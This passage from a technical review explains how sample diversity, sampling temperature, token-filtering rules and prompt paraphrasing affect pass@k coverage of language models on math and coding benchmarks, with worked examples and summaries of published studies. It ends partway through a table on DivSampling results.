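A problem is covered if at least one sample is correct, so many differences between samples don't raise coverage. Ten different wrong answers give the same coverage as one wrong answer repeated ten times. A second correct method doesn't help on a problem that the usual method already solves, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) notes that a model can have a high pass@8 while repeating a single correct solution.

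Diversity raises coverage only if it makes the model more likely to produce correct answers that it would otherwise almost never give. With 100 samples, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 2% lifts the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 87%, while lowering the rate on an easy problem from 90% to 50% barely changes that chance.

### Why mixing conditions helps

Suppose someone draws k samples for a problem, each under its own condition, such as a different wording of the question, a different temperature or a different model. Sample j succeeds with probability p_j, independently of the others. The probability that all of them fail is

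∏(1 − p_j) ≤ (1 − p̄)^k,

where p̄ is the average of the success rates. This follows from the rule that the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of the numbers 1 − p_j is 1 − p̄, and raising both means to the power k gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only when all the success rates are equal. For a given average rate, then, unequal rates give better coverage. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan prove the case of two conditions.

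Suppose that with wording 1 of a prompt, a model solves problem A at a rate of 0.2 and never solves problem B, and that with wording 2 the rates are reversed. The table shows the chance of at least one success in ten samples.

| Ten samples | Problem A | Problem B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from wording 1 | 89% | 0% | 45% |
| Wording picked at random for each sample | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Five from each wording | 67% | 67% | 67% |

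Picking a wording at random for each sample gives a failure probability of (1 − p̄)^k, so the inequality accounts only for the step from 65% to 67%. Most of the gain comes from using both wordings. Using one wording for all ten samples means guessing which one works, and because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, this gives lower coverage on average than spreading the samples across both. An approximate mixture is therefore nearly as good as an exact split here.

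Software engineers studied the same question long before language models, because a backup program is useless if it fails on the same inputs as the main one. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes two classic models of such failures. Eckhardt and Lee showed that two programs from one development process tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Miller extended this to programs from different processes, where the chance that both fail depends on the covariance of their failure rates across inputs.

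Applied to sampling, let q₁ and q₂ be the failure rates of conditions 1 and 2 on a randomly chosen problem. Two samples from condition 1 both fail with probability

mean(q₁)² + var(q₁),

while one sample from each condition gives

mean(q₁) × mean(q₂) + cov(q₁, q₂).

If the two conditions have the same average failure rate, the mixed pair covers more problems whenever the covariance is smaller than the variance. In the example with two wordings, the variance is 0.01 and the covariance is −0.01, so one sample from each wording covers 20% of problems, compared with 18% for two samples from the same wording. Mixing two prompts that look very different would not raise coverage if they had the same success rate as each other on each problem.

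Samples that are not independent can do better still. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, point out that if no two samples ever succeeded together, pass@k would be kp, up to a maximum of 1. Ten samples at p = 0.1 would then always include a success, compared with 65% of the time for independent samples. No scheme with the same success rates could do better, because the chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Their method tries to get closer to this limit by having one model list four different solution outlines and another write a solution from each. An AI judge found that only about 70% of the solutions followed their outline.

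### What mixing costs

On any single problem, a mixture of conditions does worse than using the best condition for every sample. Five samples from each wording solve problem A 67% of the time, while ten from wording 1 would solve it 89% of the time. Someone who knows which wording suits each problem should therefore use that wording for all the samples. For someone who doesn't know, mixing reduces the risk of spending every sample on the wrong wording.

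A single wording can sometimes cover more than the mixture. If a third wording solved both problems at a rate of 0.11, ten samples from it would cover 69%, slightly more than the mixture. The mixture can also fall behind wording 1 alone if wording 2 is weaker. If wording 2 solved problem B at a rate of only 0.1, splitting the samples would lower the average success rate from 0.1 to 0.075. With two samples, the mixture would cover 15%, against 18% for wording 1 alone. With ten, it would cover 54% against 45%, because extra samples from wording 1 add little on problem A by then. If wording 2 solved B at a rate below about 0.05, the mixture would cover less at ten samples too, though it would still cover more with enough samples.

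Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan found a similar pattern in the Countdown experiment when they trained one model on each search method and drew half the samples from each. The two models' single-attempt accuracy was about the same as that of one model trained on both methods, or slightly lower, but pass@1024 was up to 8% higher. On puzzles chosen so that one of the two methods almost always failed, the gain reached 20%. Splitting the training data at random between two models sometimes helped, but did not do as well as splitting it by method. This suggests that the difference in search method mattered, not just the use of two models.

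In one comparison by Wu, Bai and colleagues, outlines lowered Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 37.2% to 31.6%, while coverage with 64 samples rose from 65.6% to 66.7%. That rise is one problem out of 90, so the result is better evidence that coverage need not fall when average accuracy does than that outlines improve coverage. When a smaller model wrote the outlines, accuracy was almost unchanged at 36.8% and coverage rose to 68.9%.

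In formal theorem proving, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compared how much different models' candidate proofs varied in the tactics (proof commands) and earlier theorems they used. Models with more varied proofs generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. But *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) found that making a base model's output as varied as possible did not by itself raise pass@k. In mathematics and programming, the models did better when training favored precision, and their samples still varied enough to cover the solution space. Making every token choice more random also makes many wrong continuations more likely.

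### Surface diversity and approach diversity

Many researchers measure diversity by differences in wording or by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, argue that such measures mostly capture surface diversity, meaning differences in wording, notation or layout. They distinguish this from approach diversity, where correct solutions to the same problem differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set the problem up, or in their viewpoint, for example using coordinates instead of classical geometry.

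Seventeen annotators labeled 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 problems from MATH as using the same approach or different ones. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. The researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even people with engineering degrees often disagree about what counts as a different approach.

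Lee and colleagues compared these labels with two common measures. Bigram distance is the fraction of all distinct two-word sequences in a pair of texts that appear in only one of them. Cosine distance compares the directions of the texts' embeddings. Both measures sometimes rated solutions that used the same method as different, and solutions that used different methods as similar. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with similar notation. Both measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the pair with different methods.

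One cause is paraphrase. The phrases "so x is 5" and "thus x equals 5" share no two-word sequence, so their bigram distance is 1, the maximum. Lee and colleagues generated rewrites that kept the approach but changed some wording or notation, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. After these light changes, solutions with the same approach were further apart than the original solutions with different approaches.

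The other cause is that most correct solutions restate the conditions, define the same quantities and format the answer in the same way. The study estimated from word overlap that this shared text made up about 61% of a typical problem's solutions. Both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems with above-average overlap, where only a small part of the text distinguishes one approach from another.

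As an alternative, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. It agreed with the reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. Of its 12 disagreements, only two were on the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other, and ten were on the 16 disputed pairs, so its judgments seem dependable only in clear cases. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also reached 85% overall but matched the annotators on only 89% of the pairs they had agreed on.

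Using the judge's groups as a reference, they tested whether five measures could identify which of two sets of four solutions to the same problem contained more approaches. The measures did well when one set contained a single approach and the other contained two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. Part of the drop could come from the judge's mistakes, since finer distinctions are harder for it too. The same pattern appeared on harder olympiad problems and with several embedding models. A surface measure can therefore detect that a model keeps repeating one method, but it is a poor guide to whether an already varied set has become more varied.

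By contrast, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) calls two simple measures, based on overlapping phrases and distinct equations, reliable proxies for diversity of reasoning, because training methods that scored higher on them also scored higher on embedding-based and AI-judged measures of diversity. But that comparison used averages for whole training methods and checked automatic measures against one another, and such measures can agree because they all respond to paraphrase. Lee and colleagues' check against human labels is stronger evidence. They also found that rewarding these two measures in training did not preserve the range of approaches.

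### Does measured diversity predict coverage?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*, measured how varied many models' correct solutions were on 50 problems and compared this with how often each model succeeded on 50 others. They did this for mathematics, programming and a maze task, measuring success by both pass@1 and pass@10. Variety correlated positively with success in five of the six cases.

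The design makes a positive correlation likely even if diversity has no effect. When a model had too few correct solutions, Li, Yang and colleagues duplicated some of them to fill the set, and they gave a model with none a diversity score of zero. Weak models therefore got low diversity scores partly because they had few correct solutions. Li, Yang and colleagues also picked whichever distance measure worked best for each task.

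Comparing samples from a single model avoids this problem. Wu, Bai and colleagues had GPT-5-mini count the distinct approaches in each group of four outlines and in the four solutions written from them. The number of approaches had a rank correlation with pass@4 of 0.59 for the outlines and 0.32 for the solutions. These correlations could partly reflect differences between problems, since a problem that allows several methods may also be easier to solve. Lee and colleagues varied the number of approaches directly while keeping the number of samples fixed, and also found that more approaches gave higher coverage.

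Selecting answers with varied embeddings did not raise coverage in one experiment. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes a method that draws a large pool of answers and selects a set whose embeddings point in different directions. On GSM8K, the most varied sets of ten covered 91.5% of the problems, against 92.5% for ten ordinary samples at the best temperature. The share of individual samples that were correct fell from 68.2% to 50.2%. An answer can be far from the others because it uses another valid method or contains an unusual mistake, and the embeddings only weakly separated correct from incorrect reasoning.

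GSM8K also leaves little room for different approaches. Lee and colleagues searched three benchmarks for problems that a small model could solve in at least three distinct ways. Of the problems they tested, 0.7% from GSM8K qualified, compared with 33% from MATH and 49% from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The GSM8K figure may be too low because their filter removed problems with very short solutions, but the difference is large. This suggests that we can learn little from results on easy arithmetic about how much diversity helps on harder mathematics.

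*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) does report a gain from selecting by meaning. Choosing 25 of 100 samples by clustering their embeddings gave up to 95% coverage, against 92% for choosing the most probable ones. The most probable samples are probably similar to one another, which would make them an easier baseline to beat than the random samples in the GSM8K experiment. Neither method can find a correct answer if none of the 100 samples contains one.

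Using several models is another way to vary the conditions, but the models may differ less than their number suggests. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) had 24 models write 50 programs for each of 1,000 contest problems and compared the correct ones with human solutions. Its diversity score is 1 when the programs are identical and equals the number of programs when they are completely dissimilar. Human solutions scored 14.27, compared with 4.84 for the most varied model and 6.69 for a pool of programs from all 24 models. When a problem had two known approaches, the models tended to use the one that was more popular among people.

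The score relies on embeddings, so it probably counts some differences in programming style as differences in method. That would raise the score of the human solutions, which come from many authors. The score also doesn't directly measure coverage, since it includes only programs that work.

The coverage gained by combining models depends on how often they fail on the same problems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes pairs of attempts by two models in which at least one is wrong, and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. This combines how often the models fail together, which limits coverage, with how often they then agree, which matters for voting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was higher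 between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If the more accurate models also fail on the same problems, combining them would add less coverage than their separate scores suggest.

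## What does changing the temperature do?

Temperature is the usual way to make a model's samples differ, because it is a single number and leaves the prompt and the model alone. At each step, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of token i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

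where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives an equivalent rule, which raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. This never changes the order of the tokens from most to least probable. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely.

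### How small changes add up over a long answer

To write a thousand-token answer, a model picks a token a thousand times. A higher temperature makes it more likely that at least one pick is an unusual token that starts a different line of reasoning, such as the name of another theorem. It also makes mistakes more likely, and the vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones.

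Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, simulate the effect of temperature with 10 proper tokens, whose logits are around 0, and 30,000 improper tokens, whose logits are −10. If all the proper logits are exactly 0, the chance of picking an improper token is 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.19% at T = 0.7 and 12% at T = 1. If each pick is independent, a thousand-token answer would contain no improper tokens 99.4% of the time at T = 0.5, 15% at T = 0.7 and practically never at T = 1.

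In the simulation, one mistake also makes the next more likely. After an improper token, the error probability p rises to 1 − (1 − p)², and after a proper one it falls to p², though never below its starting value. If p starts at 12%, three improper tokens in a row raise it to 64%, and the text may never recover. If p starts at 0.19%, a proper token almost always follows an improper one.

Real models show a similar jump. Du and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy rose slowly with temperature and then shot up. But it stayed low at the same high temperatures when they fed the model its own greedy answer, so the jump comes mostly from the model continuing text that has already gone wrong.

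Whether a higher temperature helps on a given problem depends on how the model ranks the correct answers. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, works this out for an idealized case in which the temperature applies to whole answers instead of tokens. If each answer y has a score s(y) and a probability proportional to exp(s(y)/T), the success rate p changes with temperature as

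d(log p)/dT = (average score of all answers − average score of correct answers) / T²,

where both averages weight answers by their probability. Raising the temperature helps when the correct answers score below average, which happens when the model prefers a wrong answer. It hurts when the correct answers already score above average.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how success rates on individual problems change with temperature. They used four models and three benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. If the greedy answer was correct, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, the success rate rose from zero to a single peak and then fell. Very few problems departed from this pattern.

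### Does the best temperature rise with the number of samples?

On benchmarks, the best temperature usually rises with the number of samples. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Du and colleagues saw the same trend with majority voting on MATH, although the best range changed little beyond 32 samples.

For a single problem, the best temperature doesn't depend on the number of attempts, k. Jeong, who credits the observation to Slocum and colleagues, points out that the chance of solving the problem at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^k, increases with the success rate p for every k. The temperature with the highest success rate is therefore the best one whether k is 1 or 1,000, and the usual explanation, that a larger k makes diversity more valuable, can't be right for a single problem. Increasing k instead changes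 which problems the temperature affects most. With many samples, the model solves the easy problems at any reasonable temperature, so the choice mainly affects the hard ones.

In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems have a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T and the other half 0.25 + 0.15T, where T is the temperature, between 0 and 1. The best temperature rises with the number of samples, from 0 for one or two to 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten. It can also fall with more samples. If a fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.7 − 0.6T and the rest 0.2 + 0.6T, the best temperature drops from 1 with one sample to 0.72 with three, and approaches 0.42 as the number of samples grows.

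Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must always bring a proportionally larger benefit, or a smaller loss, on problems with lower success rates, and coverage must have a single peak as a function of temperature. The paper contains no measurements on real models, so whether these conditions hold on a given benchmark still has to be tested.

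Orly and colleagues calculate that, after k samples, one more sample adds most to coverage on problems with a success rate of about 1/k, which k samples solve about 63% of the time. It adds only about 37% as much on problems with a success rate about three times higher or six times lower. A developer tuning the temperature for 100 samples therefore mostly needs test problems that the model solves about once in 100 attempts.

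### Sampling at several temperatures

A mixture of temperatures might cover more problems if different problems have different best temperatures. Wu and colleagues, who reported the plateau at 13,312 samples, tested this with four Qwen3 models. For each problem, they drew one sample at temperature 0 and 1,024 at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1. Their benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, the 134 hardest problems of MATH500 (a subset of MATH), 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and 200 Hi-ToM stories that test reasoning about what characters believe. The table compares the coverage of 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 with the coverage of all samples from all temperatures.

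| Model | Average, T = 0.6 | Average, all temperatures | AIME 2025, T = 0.6 | AIME 2025, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.7% | 54.9% | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8% | 57.2% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2% | 76.1% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

The average gain was 7.3 points. It ranged from 0.8 points for the largest model on MATH500 to 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM.

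This effect is hard to see in average accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, the share of correct samples was nearly the same at every temperature on all five benchmarks. On one AIME problem, which is to find the number of zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π, the model was correct in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. On a 30-problem benchmark, those two successes raise average accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points but coverage by 3.3 points. This may be why an earlier study by Renze, which measured average accuracy, found that temperature had little effect on problem solving.

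Two successes are also weak evidence that the temperature made the difference. Even if the success rate were the same at T = 0.9 as at 0.7, a run of 1,024 samples would contain no correct answer about 13% of the time. With a dozen temperatures and many hard problems, chance alone will make some problems look solvable at only one temperature.

Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, the same model after additional reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers). Both models wrote long reasoning on AIME 2025. The Polaris model sampled at T = 1.4, and the original drew 128 samples at each temperature up to 1.4. No single temperature brought the original's coverage quite up to the Polaris model's. When the original's samples from all temperatures were combined, each model left three problems unsolved, two of them the same. The coverage was equal only with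 many samples, and the Polaris model was clearly ahead with a few.

Sampling at twelve temperatures takes about twelve times as much compute as sampling at one, so Wu and colleagues designed a voting rule that stops sampling early on easy problems. In each round, the model writes one more answer at every temperature. Sampling on a problem stops once at least 80% of the answers at each temperature agree and the most common answer is the same at every temperature. They use the vote only to decide when to stop, not to choose which answer to return. They also dropped temperatures 0.1 to 0.3, since sampling at higher temperatures solved the same problems.

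This reduced the computation by 27% to 46% on average, depending on the model, without lowering coverage on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. Dropping three of the twelve temperatures accounts for 25 percentage points of that reduction. The rule works the same way whether the samples agree on a right answer or a wrong one, and on Hi-ToM all four models lost coverage, with Qwen3-1.7B falling from 55% to 42%.

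### How much of the gain comes from temperature?

In the table, the mixture has about twelve times as many samples as the baseline, so some of the gain could come from sampling more. Wu and colleagues controlled for this with the 13,312-sample run at a single temperature, which used slightly more samples than the mixture.

However, this control covers only Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at T = 0.7, where the mixture led by 6.67 points, or two problems out of 30. It led the original baseline, T = 0.6, by four problems, so part of that gain probably came from a baseline temperature that suited these problems less well. Errors in GPT-5's grading could also explain a two-problem lead. For the other models and benchmarks, nobody knows how much of the average gain of 7.3 points would remain with equal numbers of samples.

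Orly and colleagues provide a fairer test because they compare strategies at equal numbers of samples. From the measured success rates, they calculated the best possible division of k samples among temperatures. For n problems and K_j samples at temperature j, this means minimizing

(1/n) Σ_i ∏_j (1 − p_ij)^(K_j),

where p_ij is the success rate on problem i at temperature j. The best mixture beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some number of samples. But when they chose the single temperature separately for each k, most of that advantage disappeared. An even split across temperatures, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, did somewhat worse than a well-tuned single temperature, though never by much.

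One temperature that works fairly well on every problem can beat a split between two specialized ones, as with the third wording in the earlier example. Suppose there are two problems, and each of two temperatures solves a different one 10% of the time and never solves the other. Splitting 20 samples evenly between them gives 65% coverage. A compromise temperature that solves both problems 6% of the time gives 71%, but one that solves them 3% of the time gives only 46%. When success rates are low, splitting is better only if the best rate is more than twice the compromise rate. Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature often gives at least half of each problem's best rate, even for hard problems.

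Their result probably describes most uses of repeated sampling better than the 7.3-point gain does. It is least certain for problems that a model solves once or twice in a thousand attempts, because 1,500 samples are too few to estimate such rates well. Wu and colleagues' argument depends on those problems. Tuning the temperature also requires problems with known answers. When none are available, splitting the samples evenly across temperatures is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a bad one.

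### Setting the temperature automatically

Du and colleagues use the entropy jump to choose a temperature without needing to know the correct answers. Their method, TURN, samples at a range of temperatures and finds the one at which the logarithm of the entropy starts to curve upward. It uses that temperature for majority voting and adds 0.1 for best-of-n, where a few bad samples do less harm.

TURN was tested with 13 models on 200 MATH problems, using majority voting, and with 13 models on 100 short programming problems, using unit tests to score answers. The temperature it chose came within two percentage points of the best accuracy for 12 of the 13 models in mathematics and 11 of the 13 in programming. Compared with the best temperature, it lost an average of about 0.3 points in mathematics and 0.6 in programming. The best fixed temperatures, 0.7 for mathematics and 0.9 for programming,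 lost 0.8 and 0.9 points, so TURN's advantage over them is about one problem or less per model. TURN is more useful for avoiding a bad choice, since a temperature of 0.1 lost 8.6 points in mathematics and 22.5 in programming.

The best temperature also depended on how the model was trained. Du and colleagues suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. A specialized model puts less probability on unsuitable tokens, so raising the temperature does less harm.

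Other methods change the temperature while the model is writing. In *EDT*, Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024) set it according to the model's confidence in the next token, measured by entropy. They report better results than existing temperature strategies on several text-generation tasks, but no single group of settings worked for every task. Such methods aim to improve the individual answer, which does not guarantee higher coverage.

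### Leaving out unlikely tokens

Software can also limit the damage from high temperatures by excluding unlikely tokens before each pick. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

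Du and colleagues' invented vocabulary shows the idea behind min-p. At T = 2, the 30,000 improper tokens together have 95% of the probability, although each has less than 1% of the probability of a proper token. Top-p with p = 0.9 would keep thousands of them, while min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would remove them all.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the evidence that min-p helps in practice. It re-analyzes the experiments from the paper by Nguyen and colleagues that introduced the method, and finds weak evidence of an occasional benefit at high temperatures, where results are clearly worse than at ordinary ones. A user who can lower the temperature would therefore gain little from min-p. The critique also disputes the original paper's usage figures, which counted the popularity of software packages that merely include min-p. The critique's conclusions rest on the original data and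 new runs of the original code, so other experiments could still find a larger benefit.

All three rules can also reduce coverage. If a rule excludes a token that a correct solution requires, no number of samples will produce that solution.

### Reasoning models and repetitive loops

At low temperatures, models trained to write long reasoning can get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave AIME problems to nine open models and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for a version with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on answers from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.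 OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

Pipis and colleagues explain one cause of looping with a small example. Suppose that in the training data the next step moves forward 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the correct forward step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five 14%. Going back is then the most probable single step, so greedy decoding always chooses it. Sampling at T = 1 would break the loop, although it would often pick the wrong forward step.

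Higher temperatures largely removed the loops, but the smaller OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to prevent loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics and reasoning.

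### Models that no longer let users set the temperature

Several vendors no longer let users set the temperature on some models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores them if sent. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. According to the developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's documentation states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and that future generations will reject requests containing them.

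Whether users can change the temperature of an OpenAI model depends on the model and its settings. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message a user quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.4 accepts other values only with its reasoning turned off. Users who can't change the temperature have to vary something else, such as the prompt. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still choose any temperature.

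## What do paraphrasing the question and varying the prompt do?

Changing the text a model reads also makes its samples differ, and this works on models whose temperature is fixed. Two wordings that mean the same thing to a person can lead a model to different answers. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo reword GSM8K problems and then answer each version 40 times. On one problem, 5% of the answers to the original wording were correct, and a majority vote returned 1.54 when the correct answer was 40. Every answer to the new wording was correct.

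That example is extreme, but large changes were common. About 12% of paraphrases raised the success rate by more than 25 percentage points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points. With 40 samples per wording, chance alone would produce a change that large on at most about 3% of problems, so most of these changes are real. Some may reflect a change in meaning, because a model wrote the paraphrases and could have dropped a condition or cleared up an ambiguity.

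### Does rigid answer checking exaggerate the effect?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers check answers. A program that looks for a fixed pattern can reject a correct answer because a new prompt led the model to phrase it differently. The study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared pattern matching with an AI judge that scores answers by meaning. With the judge, accuracy and model rankings changed much less across templates.

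Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, reply that the objection doesn't apply to their experiments, which extract answers the same way for every method and compare a model's answers with one another. This defense is only partial, because a single extraction rule can fail more often on some wordings than on others. The objection is harder to apply to the example from Zhou and colleagues, because 1.54 and 40 are different numbers however a program reads them.

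The average can also stay stable while the answers to individual questions change with the wording. In the GSM8K experiment, large gains and large losses were about equally common, so they would mostly cancel out in the average. Coverage depends on which problems each wording solves. In the earlier example with problems A and B, the two wordings had the same average success rate, but using both raised coverage from 45% to 67%.

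AI judges' verdicts may also depend on how their own prompts are worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this sensitivity.

### Splitting the samples over several paraphrases

Zhou and colleagues based a method on this sensitivity. The model writes K paraphrases of a problem, answers each one N/K times, and returns the most common of the N answers. They kept N at 40, so more paraphrases meant fewer answers to each. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems), MATH and the mathematics questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test.

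| Wordings used | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| 1 paraphrase | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% | 59.8% |
| 2 paraphrases | 76.0% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| 4 paraphrases | 77.7% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 64.6% |
| 8 paraphrases | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% | 65.6% |

Using a single paraphrase instead of the original wording lowered scores by four points on average. Spreading the answers over eight paraphrases made up for this loss and added about two points. Each benchmark contributed at most 300 problems, so a difference of a point or two in any one column is unreliable, but the averages rise steadily with the number of paraphrases. The mixtures left out the original wording, and including it might have helped, since it did better than a typical paraphrase.

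To get better paraphrases, the researchers showed the model eight examples that had raised the success rate on other problems by at least 30 points. The average was then 62.7% with one paraphrase and 66.6% with eight. Finding such examples requires some problems with known answers. GPT-4 gained less, solving between zero and four more problems out of 100 from each benchmark with paraphrases than without.

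All of these figures are accuracies after a vote. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead measured coverage in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. They used HumanEval, the 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. With ten samples per problem, rephrasing raised the coverage of four models by 6.5% to 13.7%. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain on a coverage of 80% would bring it to 88%. They are probably a little too high, because each is the best of three variants that differed in who wrote the paraphrases. Translating the problem from English into Chinese and back raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage by 5.7%.

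### Prompts that name an approach or a persona

A paraphrase leaves the choice of method to the model. Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, wrote prompts that each ask for a particular method:

1. The model reads a question from the benchmark and names up to five approaches to it, such as "working backwards" or "using visualizations". After 100 rounds of this, the researchers keep the three to five most frequent approaches.
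2. The model suggests personas that suit the task, such as Alan Turing or a mathematics professor.
3. The researchers try out the combinations of persona and approach on fewer than 20 questions and keep the best ones.
4. The model rewrites the worked examples in the prompt to match each combination.
5. The model answers once with each prompt at temperature zero, and the most common answer wins.

On AQuA, five such prompts raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8% and GPT-4's from 71.9% to 84.3%. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks in a given order, three prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on the larger puzzles from 40% to 69.6%. A vote among ten ordinary samples reached only 41.2%.

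Part of this gain comes from better prompts rather than variety. Naik and colleagues also tested some of the prompts individually. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer as "Dr. Patel: A renowned mathematician" raised accuracy on AQuA to 65.8%, which accounts for about half of the total improvement. On the larger Blocksworld puzzles, the best single prompt reached 58.8%, well over half of the improvement.

The most dramatic result was on graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that connected points have different colors. Coverage was 23% with ten ordinary samples and 97% with three varied prompts. A reliable external checker picked out the correct colorings, so these figures measure coverage. Three prompts can cover 97% of the problems only if their success rates add up to at least 97%, so they must average at least 32%. The standard prompt succeeded 15% of the time, so the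 new prompts must have succeeded at least twice as often on average, regardless of how much their variety helped.

A version that uses less compute puts all the approaches into one prompt and has the model work through them in a single answer. It did worse, solving 57% of the larger Blocksworld puzzles and 74% of the graph coloring problems. One likely reason is that later solutions can repeat an earlier one's mistake. The method also needs a model that follows instructions well. GPT-3.5 solved 0.6% of the larger Blocksworld puzzles with the standard prompt and did no better with the varied prompts.

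### Roles, instructions, hints and unrelated text

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared many ways of varying the prompt, an approach they call DivSampling. Before each sample, they add a randomly chosen piece of text to the prompt. This can be a role ("You are an innovator"), an instruction (for programming, to avoid mutable state or to write the tests first), or a hint that a model has already written about the particular problem. As a control, they added lines from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". With 100 samples from GPT-4o-mini on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, coverage was as follows:

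| Added text | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
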